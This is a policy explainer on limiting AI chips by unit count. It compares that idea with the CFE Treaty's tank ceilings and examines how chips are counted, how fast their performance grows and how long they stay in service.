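# Capping the number of AI chips when each new generation is more powerful

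## Limiting weapons and AI chips by number

A unit cap on AI chips limits how many a country or company may hold, buy or make. AI chips, also called accelerators, are processors designed mainly for training and running AI models. Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) are the best known. People who want to slow or control AI development are interested in these chips because they are physical objects that inspectors can find and count, while software and research ideas are much harder to track.

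A cap on AI chips could count them the way the 1990 Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (the CFE Treaty) counted tanks. Under that treaty, two military alliances each accepted a maximum number of tanks, and every tank counted as one, whether it was new or decades old. A chip cap of this kind would ignore generations, which are families of chips from one design period, such as Nvidia's Hopper (2022) and Blackwell (2024). An old chip and a new one would each count as one, even if the new one did several times the work.

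### What an AI chip does

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights little by little until the model's outputs fit the training data, and nearly all of this work is multiplication and addition. An ordinary processor does a few of these operations at a time. An AI chip has thousands of small arithmetic units that work at once, with fast memory beside them to keep them supplied with data. Developers also use AI chips to run the trained model for its users.

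A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. The number of FLOP measures how much calculation goes into a training run, while FLOP per second (FLOP/s) measures how fast a chip or a group of chips can calculate (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025). The first is like the length of a journey, and the second is like the speed of a car. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, which proposes a system for pausing AI development, Al Ramiah and colleagues treat the total FLOP of a training run as a key determinant of what the model can do. They report that the computing power behind the leading models grew 1.5 billion-fold in fourteen years.

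A rough calculation shows why the number of chips matters. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight model from 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Nvidia's H100, the main chip of the Hopper generation, can perform about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in the 16-bit arithmetic commonly used for training. At half that speed, a single H100 would need 10¹⁰ seconds, or more than 300 years, to train the model. Ten thousand of them, at the same efficiency, would finish in under twelve days. Scher and colleagues therefore assume that frontier AI, meaning the most capable models of the day, requires thousands of specialised chips. They think this requirement makes limits enforceable, since the chips are expensive and come from a concentrated supply chain.

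Because chips differ in speed, analysts often convert them into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would supply the same computing power. A data centre with 1,000 H100s and 1,000 newer chips, each 2.5 times as fast, has 2,000 chips but 3,500 H100-equivalents. A unit cap limits the number of chips, but the models that the owner can train depend much more on the chips' total computing power.

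Al Ramiah and colleagues point out that slow memory can keep a chip well below its theoretical speed, and that large training runs also depend on how quickly chips exchange data. They still prefer FLOP and FLOP/s as the main trigger for regulation because the other measures are more complex and more variable.

### How the CFE Treaty counted tanks

Twenty-two members of NATO and the Warsaw Pact signed the CFE Treaty in Paris on 19 November 1990. Its purpose was to remove the capability for surprise attack and large-scale offensives in Europe. The official text, in the British Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* (1993), sets ceilings for five categories of equipment between the Atlantic and the Urals. Each of the two groups of states could have at most:

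| Category | Ceiling for each group of states |
|---|---|
| Battle tanks | 20,000 |
| Armoured combat vehicles | 30,000 |
| Artillery pieces | 20,000 |
| Combat aircraft | 6,800 |
| Attack helicopters | 2,000 |

Of the 20,000 tanks, no more than 16,500 could be in active units, and the rest had to be in designated storage sites. No single country could have more than 13,300. The parties had 40 months from the treaty's entry into force to reduce their holdings to these levels. *Verification of the CFE Treaty* (Koulik and Kokoski, 1991) gives the holdings at signature as 24,366 tanks for NATO and 31,713 for the Warsaw Pact countries, so the Warsaw Pact countries had to give up more than a third of theirs.

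The definition of a battle tank covered tracked armoured fighting vehicles that weighed at least 16.5 tonnes unladen and carried a gun of at least 75 millimetres calibre with a full 360-degree traverse. It also covered new wheeled vehicles that met all the other criteria. Each vehicle that met the definition counted as one tank, regardless of how far it exceeded the minimum weight or gun calibre.

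The treaty's *Protocol on Existing Types of Conventional Armaments and Equipment*, available on the Federation of American Scientists website, lists the types that qualified. They include the Soviet T-55 of the 1950s, the American M-1, the German Leopard 2 and even the T-34, a tank of the Second World War. All models and versions of a listed type counted as that type, so an M1A1 counted as an M-1 even though it had a larger gun than the first M-1. A T-55, an M1A1 and a Leopard 2 each took up one place under the ceiling.

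The protocol also shows how little the parties needed to know about one another's tanks. For each model, they exchanged photographs and the tank's type, national name, main gun calibre and unladen weight. The required data did not include armour, engine power or aiming equipment. When an army brought a new model into service, it notified the other parties and sent the same details, and the parties then updated the list without changing the ceilings.

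The negotiators went further in one category. Of the 30,000 armoured combat vehicles allowed, at most 18,000 could be infantry fighting vehicles or heavy armament combat vehicles, which carry stronger weapons than ordinary troop carriers. This limit distinguished between kinds of vehicle, but within each kind an old vehicle counted the same as a new one, as with tanks.

The treaty thus allowed quality to rise while numbers fell. Koulik and Kokoski note that it placed no restrictions on production and that every party could modernise its forces. NATO used this freedom at once. In December 1990 its defence ministers endorsed a plan to pass surplus modern equipment to allies, who would destroy older equipment in exchange. Under this plan, known as "cascading", the United States, Germany, the Netherlands and Italy expected to give more than 2,700 tanks to countries such as Greece, Turkey and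 Spain.

### Why a plain count suited the negotiators

Inspectors can verify a plain count without learning much else. *Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* (Houser, 1990), an Argonne National Laboratory study, compared the two sides' proposals during the talks. Houser judged that both alliances, especially NATO, wanted the least intrusive verification possible, and that neither would welcome costly methods or accept a long-term foreign presence on its territory. Counting vehicles fits those limits well, because an inspector only has to walk along a row of tanks, compare them with photographs and check the total against the declared one. Grading the same tanks by quality would have required examining their armour, sights and ammunition, which armies have good reason to keep secret.

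A plain count also leaves less to argue about. Koulik and Kokoski observe that ambiguous definitions had caused trouble in many earlier agreements, and the CFE negotiators faced the same problem. When the two alliances published figures for their forces in late 1988 and early 1989, the numbers differed substantially, mainly because the alliances counted different things. NATO included artillery from 100 millimetres upwards, while the Warsaw Pact included artillery from 75 millimetres and mortars from 50 millimetres. After the negotiators agreed on a definition of artillery, they held a trial exchange of data in April 1990, and nobody reported a discrepancy.

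The simple rule still did not end all disputes. The parties disagreed over how many of the Soviet Union's MT-LB vehicles were troop carriers and how many were look-alikes that towed guns or served as ambulances. A more serious dispute began when the Soviet Union moved three motorised rifle divisions into its coastal defence forces and declared them outside the treaty. It ended only in June 1991, when Moscow agreed to cut its holdings by the number of weapons in its coastal defence and naval infantry units, including 933 tanks. Both disputes were about whether a weapon counted at all. A system of quality scores would probably have led to more disputes, because the parties could also have argued about how much each type of weapon should count.

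*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) reviews the treaties under which the United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia, limited the number or types of their ready-to-use nuclear weapons. Under the stricter treaties, each side declared the number, types and locations of its weapons, and the other side checked the declarations with satellites and on-site inspections, which mostly involved simple measurement. Baker finds no known major failure in the strongest of these systems. He thinks verification could work for AI chips too, but only after substantial preparation, including developing ways to inspect chips without exposing the data and software on them. He is considering rules on how developers use chips. A cap on the number of chips alone would be easier to verify, though inspectors would still need to find chips at undeclared sites.

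The CFE Treaty no longer operates as intended. Countries destroyed more than 72,000 pieces of military equipment under it, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Formally Withdraws From CFE Treaty*. Russia suspended its participation on 12 December 2007, according to the UK Ministry of Defence (2015), and stopped supplying data on its forces. Meduza's *NATO condemns Russia’s withdrawal from Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* (2023) reports that in 2015 Russia announced it would no longer attend the treaty's consultative group. The treaty's official register, the Dutch Treaty Database's *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe*, records Russia's full withdrawal on 7 November 2023. NATO members responded by suspending the treaty on their side, and Belarus suspended it in June 2024.

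The treaty collapsed for reasons other than its counting rule. Belgium, France and Germany said they suspended it because Russia had invaded Ukraine and, having left the treaty, no longer reciprocated. Arms Control Today (2025) calls the treaty defunct but suggests that its definitions and categories could one day inspire a ceasefire in Ukraine.

### A cap that ignores generations

Applied to chips, the tank rule becomes a generation-blind unit cap. Such a cap sets a whole number N and forbids a party to exceed it, and each AI chip adds exactly one to the party's count, whatever its age, speed or generation. If n<sub>g</sub> is the number of chips of generation g that a party has, the rule is

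$$\sum_g n_g \le N.$$

Each of the N places is a slot, which one chip of any generation can fill. The computing power of the party's fleet, meaning all the AI chips it has in service, is a different sum. With p<sub>g</sub> for the performance of one chip of generation g, it is

$$C = \sum_g n_g\, p_g.$$

Only the second expression includes performance, so a party can raise C without adding chips. A generation-blind cap may still use performance to decide which processors are AI chips, as the CFE Treaty used weight and calibre to decide which vehicles were tanks. But a chip that far exceeds the performance threshold counts the same as one that barely meets it.

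A limit on the number of chips can apply at different points in a chip's life, and its effect depends on which point is chosen. The figures in the table are invented for illustration.

| Form of cap | Example | What happens when an owner retires a chip |
|---|---|---|
| Stock held | A country may have at most 1 million AI chips in service | A slot opens for a new chip |
| Yearly production | A manufacturer may make at most 2 million AI chips a year | The limit is unaffected |
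| Yearly purchases | A country may import at most 100,000 AI chips a year | The limit is unaffected |
| Chips in one cluster | A data centre may link at most 1,000 AI chips together | A slot opens in that cluster |

The CFE ceilings limited how many tanks a country could hold. A country at its ceiling had to remove an old tank from the count before adding a new one, but there was no limit on how many tanks factories could produce. By contrast, the rules Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest for their proposed pause include limits on how many chips companies may produce or sell.

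Yearly caps let holdings build up. A country that imports 100,000 chips a year and uses each for five years ends up with 500,000 in use, after which new chips only replace old ones. If it used each chip for longer, the same yearly cap would allow a larger total. A cap on the total number of chips held would set the same limit however long each chip was used.

Cluster caps limit the concentration of chips, which matters because a large training run needs many chips working closely together. The CFE Treaty similarly limited the concentration of weapons by dividing its territory into zones. In the innermost zone, which covered Germany, Poland and five of their neighbours and near neighbours, each alliance could keep at most 7,500 tanks in active units. Koulik and Kokoski explain that the zones were meant to stop either side from massing forces near the dividing line.

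Scher and colleagues propose to prohibit concentrations of AI chips above 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. This limit applies to computing power, so it permits fewer chips when each chip is more powerful. A rule of "sixteen chips per site" would allow sixteen chips that are each four times as fast as an H100. Together they would amount to 64 H100-equivalents, four times the proposed limit.

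A cap that counts AI chips regardless of generation is mostly hypothetical. No arms-control treaty limits chips this way, and researchers who draft such agreements often prefer to set limits in units of computing power. But some proposals and export quotas come close because they specify how many chips are allowed, and a simple number appeals to negotiators today as it did in 1990.

Tanks suited a numerical limit because armies keep them for decades, so a ceiling of 20,000 allowed about the same force from one year to the next. The performance of new AI chips doubles about every two years, and owners replace their chips within a few years, so a fixed limit on the number of chips would allow increasing amounts of computing power.

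## What counts as one chip and how fast it improves

A cap of 100,000 AI chips needs a rule for what counts as one chip. An AI chip contains smaller pieces of silicon and sits inside larger assemblies, and people in the industry use "chip" and "GPU" for several of these levels. The CFE negotiators did not have this problem with tanks, because a tank is a single vehicle. The choice of definition can change the amount of hardware a cap allows by a factor of sixteen, and it also changes how fast "one chip" appears to improve.

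### Dies, packages and boards

A factory prints many copies of a circuit on a silicon wafer, then cuts the wafer into rectangles called dies. The manufacturer mounts one or more dies and stacks of fast memory on a base to make a package. Server builders attach packages to circuit boards, and a rack holds many of these boards.

An H100 package holds one large compute die, which does the arithmetic, so counting compute dies and counting packages give the same number. A Blackwell package holds two compute dies, and a fast link between them lets software treat them as one GPU. Nvidia sells many of these packages in pairs, on a board called the GB200 superchip that also carries a CPU. Another Nvidia board, the HGX, holds eight packages.

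Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, rates a Blackwell package at about 2.5 H100-equivalents on a GB200 board and about 2.3 on an HGX board, where it runs a little slower. On those figures, a cap of 100,000 would allow the following:

| What counts as one chip | Blackwell packages allowed | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Compute die | 50,000 | 125,000 |
| Package | 100,000 | 250,000 |
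| GB200 board with two packages | 200,000 | 500,000 |
| HGX board with eight packages | 800,000 | about 1,800,000 |

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has mixed two of these definitions in one comparison. In late 2025 he said that Nvidia had shipped 4 million Hopper GPUs and 6 million Blackwell GPUs outside China. Epoch AI points out that he was counting the two dies in each Blackwell package separately, so Nvidia had shipped 3 million Blackwell packages. That is 25% fewer Blackwells than Hoppers, rather than the 50% more that Huang's figures implied, although the Blackwells supplied nearly twice as much computing power in total.

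Nvidia's rack names have also switched between counting packages and counting dies. The Blackwell rack is called the NVL72 because it has 72 packages. In March 2025 Nvidia announced a rack for its next generation, Rubin, as the Vera Rubin NVL144. It also had 72 packages, but Nvidia had begun to count dies. By November 2026 NVIDIA (2026) was calling the rack the Vera Rubin NVL72, counting packages again. If a treaty limited "GPUs" and let the manufacturer define the word, a change of product name could double or halve the number of packages allowed.

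Public announcements can be just as unclear. The backers of a planned gigawatt data centre in France said it would eventually host close to 500,000 next-generation AI chips. Epoch AI notes in its database of AI supercomputers that this could mean 500,000 GPUs or 500,000 larger units with two GPUs each. Epoch AI uses the lower reading, which comes to about 1.3 million H100-equivalents, half of what the other reading would give.

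Compute dies differ greatly in size, so a cap that counted them would allow much more computing power with some designs than with others. AMD's MI300X, a competitor of the H100, divides its arithmetic among eight small dies in one package. Its peak 16-bit speed is about 1.3 times that of an H100. A cap of 100,000 compute dies would allow only 12,500 of these packages, or about 16,500 H100-equivalents, but it would allow 125,000 H100-equivalents of Blackwell hardware. Inspectors would also find dies harder to count than packages, because a cooling plate normally covers them.

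### Wafers and gaming cards

Cerebras, an American company, makes a single processor from most of a wafer instead of cutting the wafer into ordinary dies. Its WSE-3, introduced in 2024, measures 46,225 square millimetres, about 57 times the area of an H100 die. A rule that counted either dies or packages would count it as one chip, so a party allowed 100,000 chips could have as much silicon as 5.7 million H100 dies. Area is only a rough guide to performance, since Cerebras uses much of it for memory. A cap would still need a separate rule for such large processors, perhaps one that counts them by area.

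Gaming cards raise the opposite problem, because they are powerful enough for some AI work but most owners use them for something else. Nvidia's GeForce RTX 4090, a gaming card from 2022, has a peak 16-bit speed of about 330 trillion FLOP/s, slightly above the A100's 312 trillion. However, it has 24 gigabytes of memory, compared with up to 80 on the A100, and lacks the direct links that let data-centre chips exchange data quickly. These differences make it much less useful for training a large model.

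If the cap covered every processor as fast as an A100, ordinary gaming computers in a large country could contain 100,000 chips that count toward it. Excluding gaming cards altogether would let a company fill a data centre with them and stay within the limit. Epoch AI leaves gaming GPUs out of its estimates of AI chip sales, though it notes that some people who work on AI use them. That is reasonable for a statistic, but a legal limit would have to close this loophole. It could set thresholds for memory and the speed of links between chips as well as for arithmetic, or count gaming cards only when an owner gathers many of them at one site.

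The package is the most practical unit for a cap. Each package that contains at least one compute die and exceeds the performance thresholds would count as one chip, however many dies it contains. Buyers order hardware in packages or in assemblies with a known number of them, and inspectors can count packages without learning what is inside. But a cap on packages gives manufacturers a reason to put more silicon into each one.

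Even with a clear unit, outsiders do not know exactly how many chips exist. Epoch AI estimates Nvidia's shipments by dividing the company's AI computing revenue among the models on sale, then dividing each share by an estimated price. This gives about 2.5 million Blackwell packages up to October 2025, roughly 15% below the 3 million implied by Huang's statement. To cap chips at the existing number, a government would need better records from manufacturers.

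### What a newer chip adds

The next table compares four generations of Nvidia's main data-centre chip. The speeds are peak figures from Nvidia's specifications. SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference* also gives the memory figures for the H100 and B200. Memory bandwidth is how fast a chip can read data from its memory. The table shows the versions of the V100 and A100 with the most memory.

| Chip | Launch | Compute dies | 16-bit speed (trillion FLOP/s) | Memory (GB) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | Power (W) |
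|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 2017 | 1 | 125 | 32 | 0.9 | 300 |
| A100 | 2020 | 1 | 312 | 80 | 2.0 | 400 |
| H100 | 2022 | 1 | 989 | 80 | 3.35 | 700 |
| B200 | 2024 | 2 | 2,250 | 180 | 8.0 | 1,000 |

In the seven years from the V100 to the B200, the 16-bit speed of one package rose 18-fold, or about 51% a year. Memory rose less than sixfold. Power draw more than tripled, so part of the extra speed came from using more electricity. At full load, 100,000 V100s draw 30 megawatts and 100,000 B200s draw 100 megawatts, not counting cooling and other equipment.

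Chips also improve within a generation. The H200 of 2024 has the same arithmetic speed as the H100, but SemiAnalysis lists it with 141 gigabytes of memory and 4.8 terabytes per second of bandwidth. For tasks that depend mainly on reading memory, it can be about 40% faster.

Rubin followed Blackwell in 2026. *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win*, an article by the venture capital firm Wing, compares Rubin with the A100, which came out six years earlier. Speed in low-precision arithmetic rose at least 56-fold over that period, and memory bandwidth rose 11-fold. Arithmetic speed therefore almost doubled every year, while bandwidth grew by about 50% a year. The arithmetic gain is so large partly because Rubin works with shorter numbers.

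### Where the gains come from

A chip stores each number in a fixed quantity of bits, the ones and zeros of computer memory. A 16-bit number can represent many more values than a 4-bit number, which can represent only sixteen. Arithmetic on shorter numbers needs less circuitry and moves less data, so halving the length roughly doubles the speed, but it also reduces precision. Developers limit the effect of this by giving groups of short numbers a shared scaling factor and keeping the most sensitive parts of the calculation in longer formats.

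The step from the H100 to the B200 shows how much each kind of improvement contributes. The shortest format that the H100 supports is 8 bits, in which it can do 1,979 trillion operations per second. The B200 supports 4-bit numbers and can do 9,000 trillion operations per second with them, according to SemiAnalysis. The ratio breaks down into three factors:

$$\frac{9{,}000}{1{,}979} \approx 4.5 \approx \underbrace{2}_{\text{dies per package}} \times \underbrace{1.14}_{\text{speed per die}} \times \underbrace{2}_{\text{shorter numbers}}$$

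Each die became only about 14% faster at the same number of bits per number. Most of the gain came from putting two dies in each package and halving the bits per number. A unit cap that counts packages would count the two dies as one chip.

Nvidia's V100, A100 and H100, which came before Blackwell, each had a single die of a little over 800 square millimetres, yet 16-bit speed rose almost eightfold from the V100 to the H100. Nvidia achieved this by fitting nearly four times as many transistors on the die, redesigning the circuits and letting the chip draw more power. The die could not grow much larger because the machines that print circuits can expose only about 858 square millimetres at a time. Nvidia got around this limit in Blackwell by joining two dies.

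The choice of unit affects the measured rate of improvement. From the H100 to the B200, 16-bit speed rose by a factor of about 2.3 per package but only 1.14 per die. A cap on compute dies would have blocked most of that increase but would have done little about earlier gains, which took place within a single die.

Analysts can remove the effect of shorter numbers by using total processing performance (TPP), a measure from US export controls. TPP is a chip's peak operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers. The B200 scores 36,000 in both 16-bit arithmetic (2,250 × 16) and 4-bit arithmetic (9,000 × 4), although a developer who can use 4-bit numbers gets four times as many operations per second.

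Developers have often been able to switch to numbers with fewer bits. Epoch AI reports that many still trained models with 32-bit numbers in 2019, that most had probably moved to 16 bits by the early 2020s, and that some had begun to use 8 bits by 2024. This source of improvement will run out sooner than the others, because the length of a 4-bit number can be halved only twice.

### How fast chips improve each year

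Estimates of the yearly improvement differ because researchers measure different things.

| What the estimate measures | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit speed of AI hardware | 36% | 2.3 years |
| 16-bit speed per chip in leading AI supercomputers | 60% | 1.5 years |
| Speed per chip in those supercomputers, in the fastest of three formats | 80% | 1.2 years |
| Performance per dollar of chips sold since 2023 | 49% | 1.7 years |

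The lowest figure, 36%, comes from Rahman (2024), *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*. Rahman attributes the growth to higher transistor counts, other manufacturing advances and designs specialised for AI. The 36% excludes some gains from those designs, such as shorter number formats and tensor cores (circuits built to multiply whole tables of numbers), which Rahman describes as additional improvements.

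The estimates for leading supercomputers show what the largest buyers installed. Epoch AI selected 57 systems that began operating since 2019 and ranked among the world's ten most powerful AI supercomputers at the time. It fitted a trend to their peak performance per chip and found that it grew by a factor of 1.6 a year. This is higher than Rahman's result, partly because the owners of such systems tend to buy the most powerful chips available, and partly because the peak speed of those chips includes the contribution of tensor cores. The growth rate rose to 1.8 times a year when Epoch AI used each chip's fastest speed in 32-bit, 16-bit or 8-bit arithmetic.

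For Nvidia's AI chips, performance per dollar has grown more slowly than performance per chip because newer chips cost more. Epoch AI compares the P100 of 2016 with the GB300, an improved Blackwell chip from 2025. The GB300 delivers roughly 200 times the performance, measured in TPP, and costs about 5.5 times as much after inflation. Over those nine years, performance grew about 80% a year per chip and 49% a year per dollar.

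For a unit cap, performance per chip is a more relevant measure than performance per dollar, because a buyer limited to a fixed number of chips may be willing to pay more for stronger ones. The per-dollar trend also mixes different kinds of prices. Epoch AI uses market prices for Nvidia's chips, but for Google's and Amazon's it uses the cost of obtaining them from manufacturing partners, which makes those chips look cheaper.

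A doubling every two years is thus near the slow end of the estimates. After five years, new chips would be about 4.7 times as fast as today's at Rahman's rate, 10 times at the 16-bit rate for leading supercomputers, and 19 times at the highest rate for those supercomputers. Rahman's slower estimate may suit a treaty concerned with the ordinary chip on the market, but the faster ones are a better guide for the largest training systems.

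Chip performance per dollar improves unevenly. Epoch AI found that it grew by only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, when most spending still went to Hopper chips. It then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Blackwell. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) mention in *The Epoch Brief* that signs of a recent slowdown in the total computing power manufacturers add each quarter may also reflect a lull between generations. A negotiator who measured progress during such a lull would underestimate how much computing power a cap would soon allow.

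Chips on sale at the same time also differ widely in performance. In 2025, the H20, a Hopper chip that Nvidia weakened for the Chinese market, cost much less than an H100 but delivered less than a third as much performance per dollar. Among older chips, 100,000 A100s equal about 31,500 H100s by Epoch AI's conversion, while 100,000 of Google's TPU v4i chips equal only about 7,000.

### Google's TPUs in 2026

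In a single quarter of 2026, the computing power of Broadcom's TPU shipments grew faster than the number of chips because the shipments shifted to more powerful chips. Broadcom, which helps Google design its TPUs and arranges their production, shipped roughly 800,000 TPUs in its third fiscal quarter, about 65% more than in its second. The computing power of those shipments doubled to 2 million H100-equivalents, as Josh You of Epoch AI reports in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*.

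On these rounded figures, the average TPU rose from about 2.1 to 2.5 H100-equivalents in three months, a gain of around 21%. If a production cap had held Broadcom to the previous quarter's roughly 485,000 chips, this gain would still have raised the computing power of its shipments from 1 million to about 1.2 million H100-equivalents.

Broadcom began production shipments of a new model, the TPU 8i, that quarter, according to CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results*. The company's chief executive, Hock Tan, said its performance matched or exceeded that of Nvidia's Vera Rubin GPU. His comparison is weak evidence of how the two chips rank because Broadcom sells one of them, but the launch fits the timing of the shift. The 21% does not establish a steady quarterly rate, since a change of model can produce a large jump in one quarter and little change in the next.

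### Chips that run AI agents

Peak arithmetic speed is a better measure for training than for running models. For each token (a word or piece of a word) that a language model produces, the chip has to read the model's active weights and stored data about the conversation so far from memory. Wing explains that a chip serving only a few users does about one or two operations for every byte it reads, although it is designed to handle two or three hundred. Its arithmetic units are therefore idle most of the time until more data arrives.

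Serving many users together helps because the chip can read the weights once for all of them. But each conversation's stored data takes up memory, which limits how many users a chip can serve. Training largely avoids the problem by processing very large batches of data at once.

AI agents, which carry out long tasks in many steps, strain memory even more because their conversations grow so long. SemiAnalysis describes running them as a problem for the whole system. Chips must pass stored data to one another efficiently, and the system should send each request to a chip that already holds the earlier part of the conversation, to avoid repeating work.

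Jason Li of Epoch AI developed the Inference Performance Index to account for these limits ("inference" means running a trained model). Li's *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (2026) compares hardware by memory and communication between chips as well as by FLOP/s. According to Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026), the index uses the same workload for every chip and states each chip's capacity as a multiple of a GB300's.

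Nexithon Technologies reports Epoch AI's estimate that a GB300 has about 25 times the capacity of an H100 for running agents, but only 2.5 times its 8-bit speed. Measured by agent capacity, one slot under a chip cap gained 25-fold in less than three years. The estimate depends on a model of particular workloads, so it does not apply to every task. NVIDIA reports that in a separate test by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, its GB300 rack ran up to 20 times as many agents per megawatt as Hopper hardware did. Because a GB300 draws more power than an H100, the gain per chip would be larger.

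Nearly identical chips can differ in capacity depending on how they are connected. On the same index, a GB300 in a rack that links 72 chips has about 1.9 times the capacity of a B300 in a server that links eight, although both use the same silicon. Even a cap that weighted chips by FLOP/s would treat them almost alike. To capture the difference, a rule would have to include how the owner had connected them.

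Newer hardware has already raised the world's capacity for running agents faster than it has raised raw computing power. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (November 2026), Li found that this capacity had grown 4.6 times in a year, while 8-bit computing power had grown 2.6 times. Both figures include growth in the number of chips, so neither shows how much a single chip improved, but their ratio shows that each unit of raw computing power could support about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier.

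Performance also depends on how an operator uses the hardware. Nexithon Technologies describes a test in which the Vera Rubin NVL72 produced almost 49,000 tokens per second while handling 1,536 requests at once, but only about 800 while handling five. Either figure could serve as the system's official performance. Users got slower service at the higher load. Each received about 32 tokens per second instead of 161, and one request in ten waited more than nine seconds for its first token.

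An owner can increase capacity without replacing chips. WEKA, a data-storage company, and Nebius, a cloud provider, tested a server with eight B300 chips on real coding sessions by AI agents. Adding shared storage for data from earlier in each session let the server recalculate less of it and produce 3.7 times as many tokens per chip-hour. WEKA has a commercial interest in the result, and the gain applies to long sessions that reuse a lot of earlier data.

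## How long tanks and AI chips stay in service

Once a party reaches a unit cap, it can add a faster chip only by removing an old one. How fast its computing power grows therefore depends partly on how long it keeps each chip. A common estimate is that AI chips last three to five years, but people often mean different things by a chip's lifetime.

| Lifetime | Ends when |
|---|---|
| Physical life | The machine breaks and repair is not worthwhile |
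| Economic life | The machine no longer earns enough to cover its running cost |
| Accounting life | The owner has written off the whole purchase price |
| Service life | The owner retires the machine |

These lifetimes can end in any order. A company might remove a chip after four years to make room for a better one, even though the old chip still works, earns more than its electricity costs and won't be fully depreciated for another two years.

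### Tanks

The M1 Abrams tank entered service in 1980, and the US Army still relies on it. The M1A1 of the mid-1980s replaced the original 105-millimetre gun with a 120-millimetre one, and the M1A2 of the 1990s added digital electronics and a separate thermal sight for the commander. Since then the Army has mostly rebuilt the tanks it already had. A factory in Lima, Ohio, strips them down and fits them with new armour, electronics and communications. A version from the late 2010s weighs about 67 tonnes, compared with about 54 for the original.

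Some Soviet tanks have gone to war at an even greater age. In 2022, after heavy losses in Ukraine, Russia began taking T-62s, which entered service in 1961, out of storage. In 2023 it added T-54s and T-55s, which date from the 1940s and 1950s. Crews often used these tanks as artillery, well behind the front line. Ukraine also received old tanks, including 28 M-55S tanks from Slovenia. These were T-55s that Slovenia had modernised in the 1990s with a better gun and new aiming equipment.

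The CFE Treaty counted a rebuilt tank as one tank, so a country could improve its tanks without exceeding a fixed ceiling, but they improved slowly. A rebuilt Abrams still fires one gun at one target at a time, whereas Nvidia's leading chip package became 18 times as fast at 16-bit arithmetic between 2017 and 2024.

Tanks also last because they spend most of peacetime parked, while AI chips often run day and night. A chip's owner cannot rebuild it with new silicon, but better software can make it faster. Analysts at the research firm Alpine Macro estimate that software has made the A100 two to three times as fast as it was at launch (Ma, 2025, *What happens to old AI chips?*). For a larger gain, the owner has to buy a new package and, if the cap is already full, give up an old one.

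### How often chips break

Some of the shortest estimates of a chip's physical life rest on very little evidence. In *Lifespan of AI Chips*, Kshirsagar, who directs the technology policy clinic at Princeton, gives a useful life of one to three years, citing both wear and obsolescence. His only evidence for wear is one unnamed Google architect's estimate that GPUs in heavy use last one to two years, or three at most.

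In *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*, Goedecke traces this estimate to an anonymous investor's social media post. The post appears to quote an interview arranged by Tegus, a company that pays industry insiders hundreds of dollars an hour to answer technical questions. Goedecke points out that this arrangement rewards sounding confident. He also suspects that an architect who knew Google's actual failure rates would have given them.

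Failure records from large computers are more useful, and Epoch AI compares two. In 54 days of training Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 H100s, Meta recorded 268 GPU-related failures, or about one per GPU every nine years. Titan, an American supercomputer with 18,688 older Nvidia GPUs, averaged one failure per GPU every 2.9 years.

A failure can interrupt a chip's work without destroying it, so chips last longer than these averages suggest. Even if every failure in Meta's record had destroyed a chip, about 72% of the H100s would still work after three years and 57% after five, assuming a constant failure rate.

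Titan ran long enough to test this reasoning. If every failure there had been fatal, only about a third of the GPUs would have survived three years. Goedecke reports that more than 95% survived that long in the best-cooled part of the machine. After six years, survival in that part ranged from just over 60% to more than 90%, depending on a GPU's position. He chose the coolest GPUs to exclude damage from poor cooling, so survival across the whole machine was lower.

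Neither record is enough to determine how long today's chips can run. Meta's covers less than two months, which is too short to show wear in a chip's fifth year. Titan's covers six years, but its GPUs drew about 235 watts each, a third of what an H100 draws. Chips that draw more power produce more heat, which can damage them.

Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, said that AI processors now fail more often than in the past because they run so hot. The news agency AFP reported his remarks in a December 2025 article, carried by SpaceDaily, and also cited a 9% annual failure rate from Meta's Llama study. Epoch AI's count for the same study works out at 11%. Titan's rate was about 34%, so these two systems don't support Luria's comparison, though their operators may have defined failures differently.

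Epoch AI puts the typical lifespan of an AI chip at three to six years. This range draws on the same failure estimates, since few owners publish when they retire chips.

### From training to lighter work

Most chips move to less demanding work before they break. Epoch AI identified the last frontier model trained on each chip design, defining a frontier model as one of the ten largest by training compute when published. For five designs from the V100 onwards, the median time from the chip's release to that model's publication was 3.9 years, with a range of 2.3 to 4.5 years.

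These figures count from the release of a chip design, but many buyers receive their chips long after that. A company that buys a chip two years after launch can expect less than two years of frontier training from it. This may be why experts interviewed for CNN's *The big wrinkle in the multitrillion-dollar AI buildout* (2025) gave a shorter estimate, that a chip can train large language models for 18 months to three years and then do less intensive work for several more years.

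SiliconANGLE's *Resetting GPU depreciation* (2025) describes a "value cascade" in which owners use a chip in years one and two to train new models, in years three and four to answer users who expect a quick reply, and in years five and six to process large batches of work that can wait. This timetable is an analyst's model of how owners could use their chips, and many of the companies that SiliconANGLE covers sponsor its work.

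### What company accounts assume

When a company buys a chip, it depreciates it, which means spreading the cost over the years it expects to use the chip. A $30,000 chip costs $5,000 a year on a six-year schedule and $10,000 a year on a three-year schedule. The longer schedule makes early profits look higher, but if the company scraps the chip after three years, it has to write off the remaining $15,000 at once.

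| Company | Accounting life of most servers, 2025 |
|---|---|
| Alphabet | 6 years |
| Microsoft | 6 years |
| CoreWeave | 6 years |
| Meta | 5.5 years |
| Amazon | 5 to 6 years |
| Lambda | 5 years |
| Nebius | 4 years |
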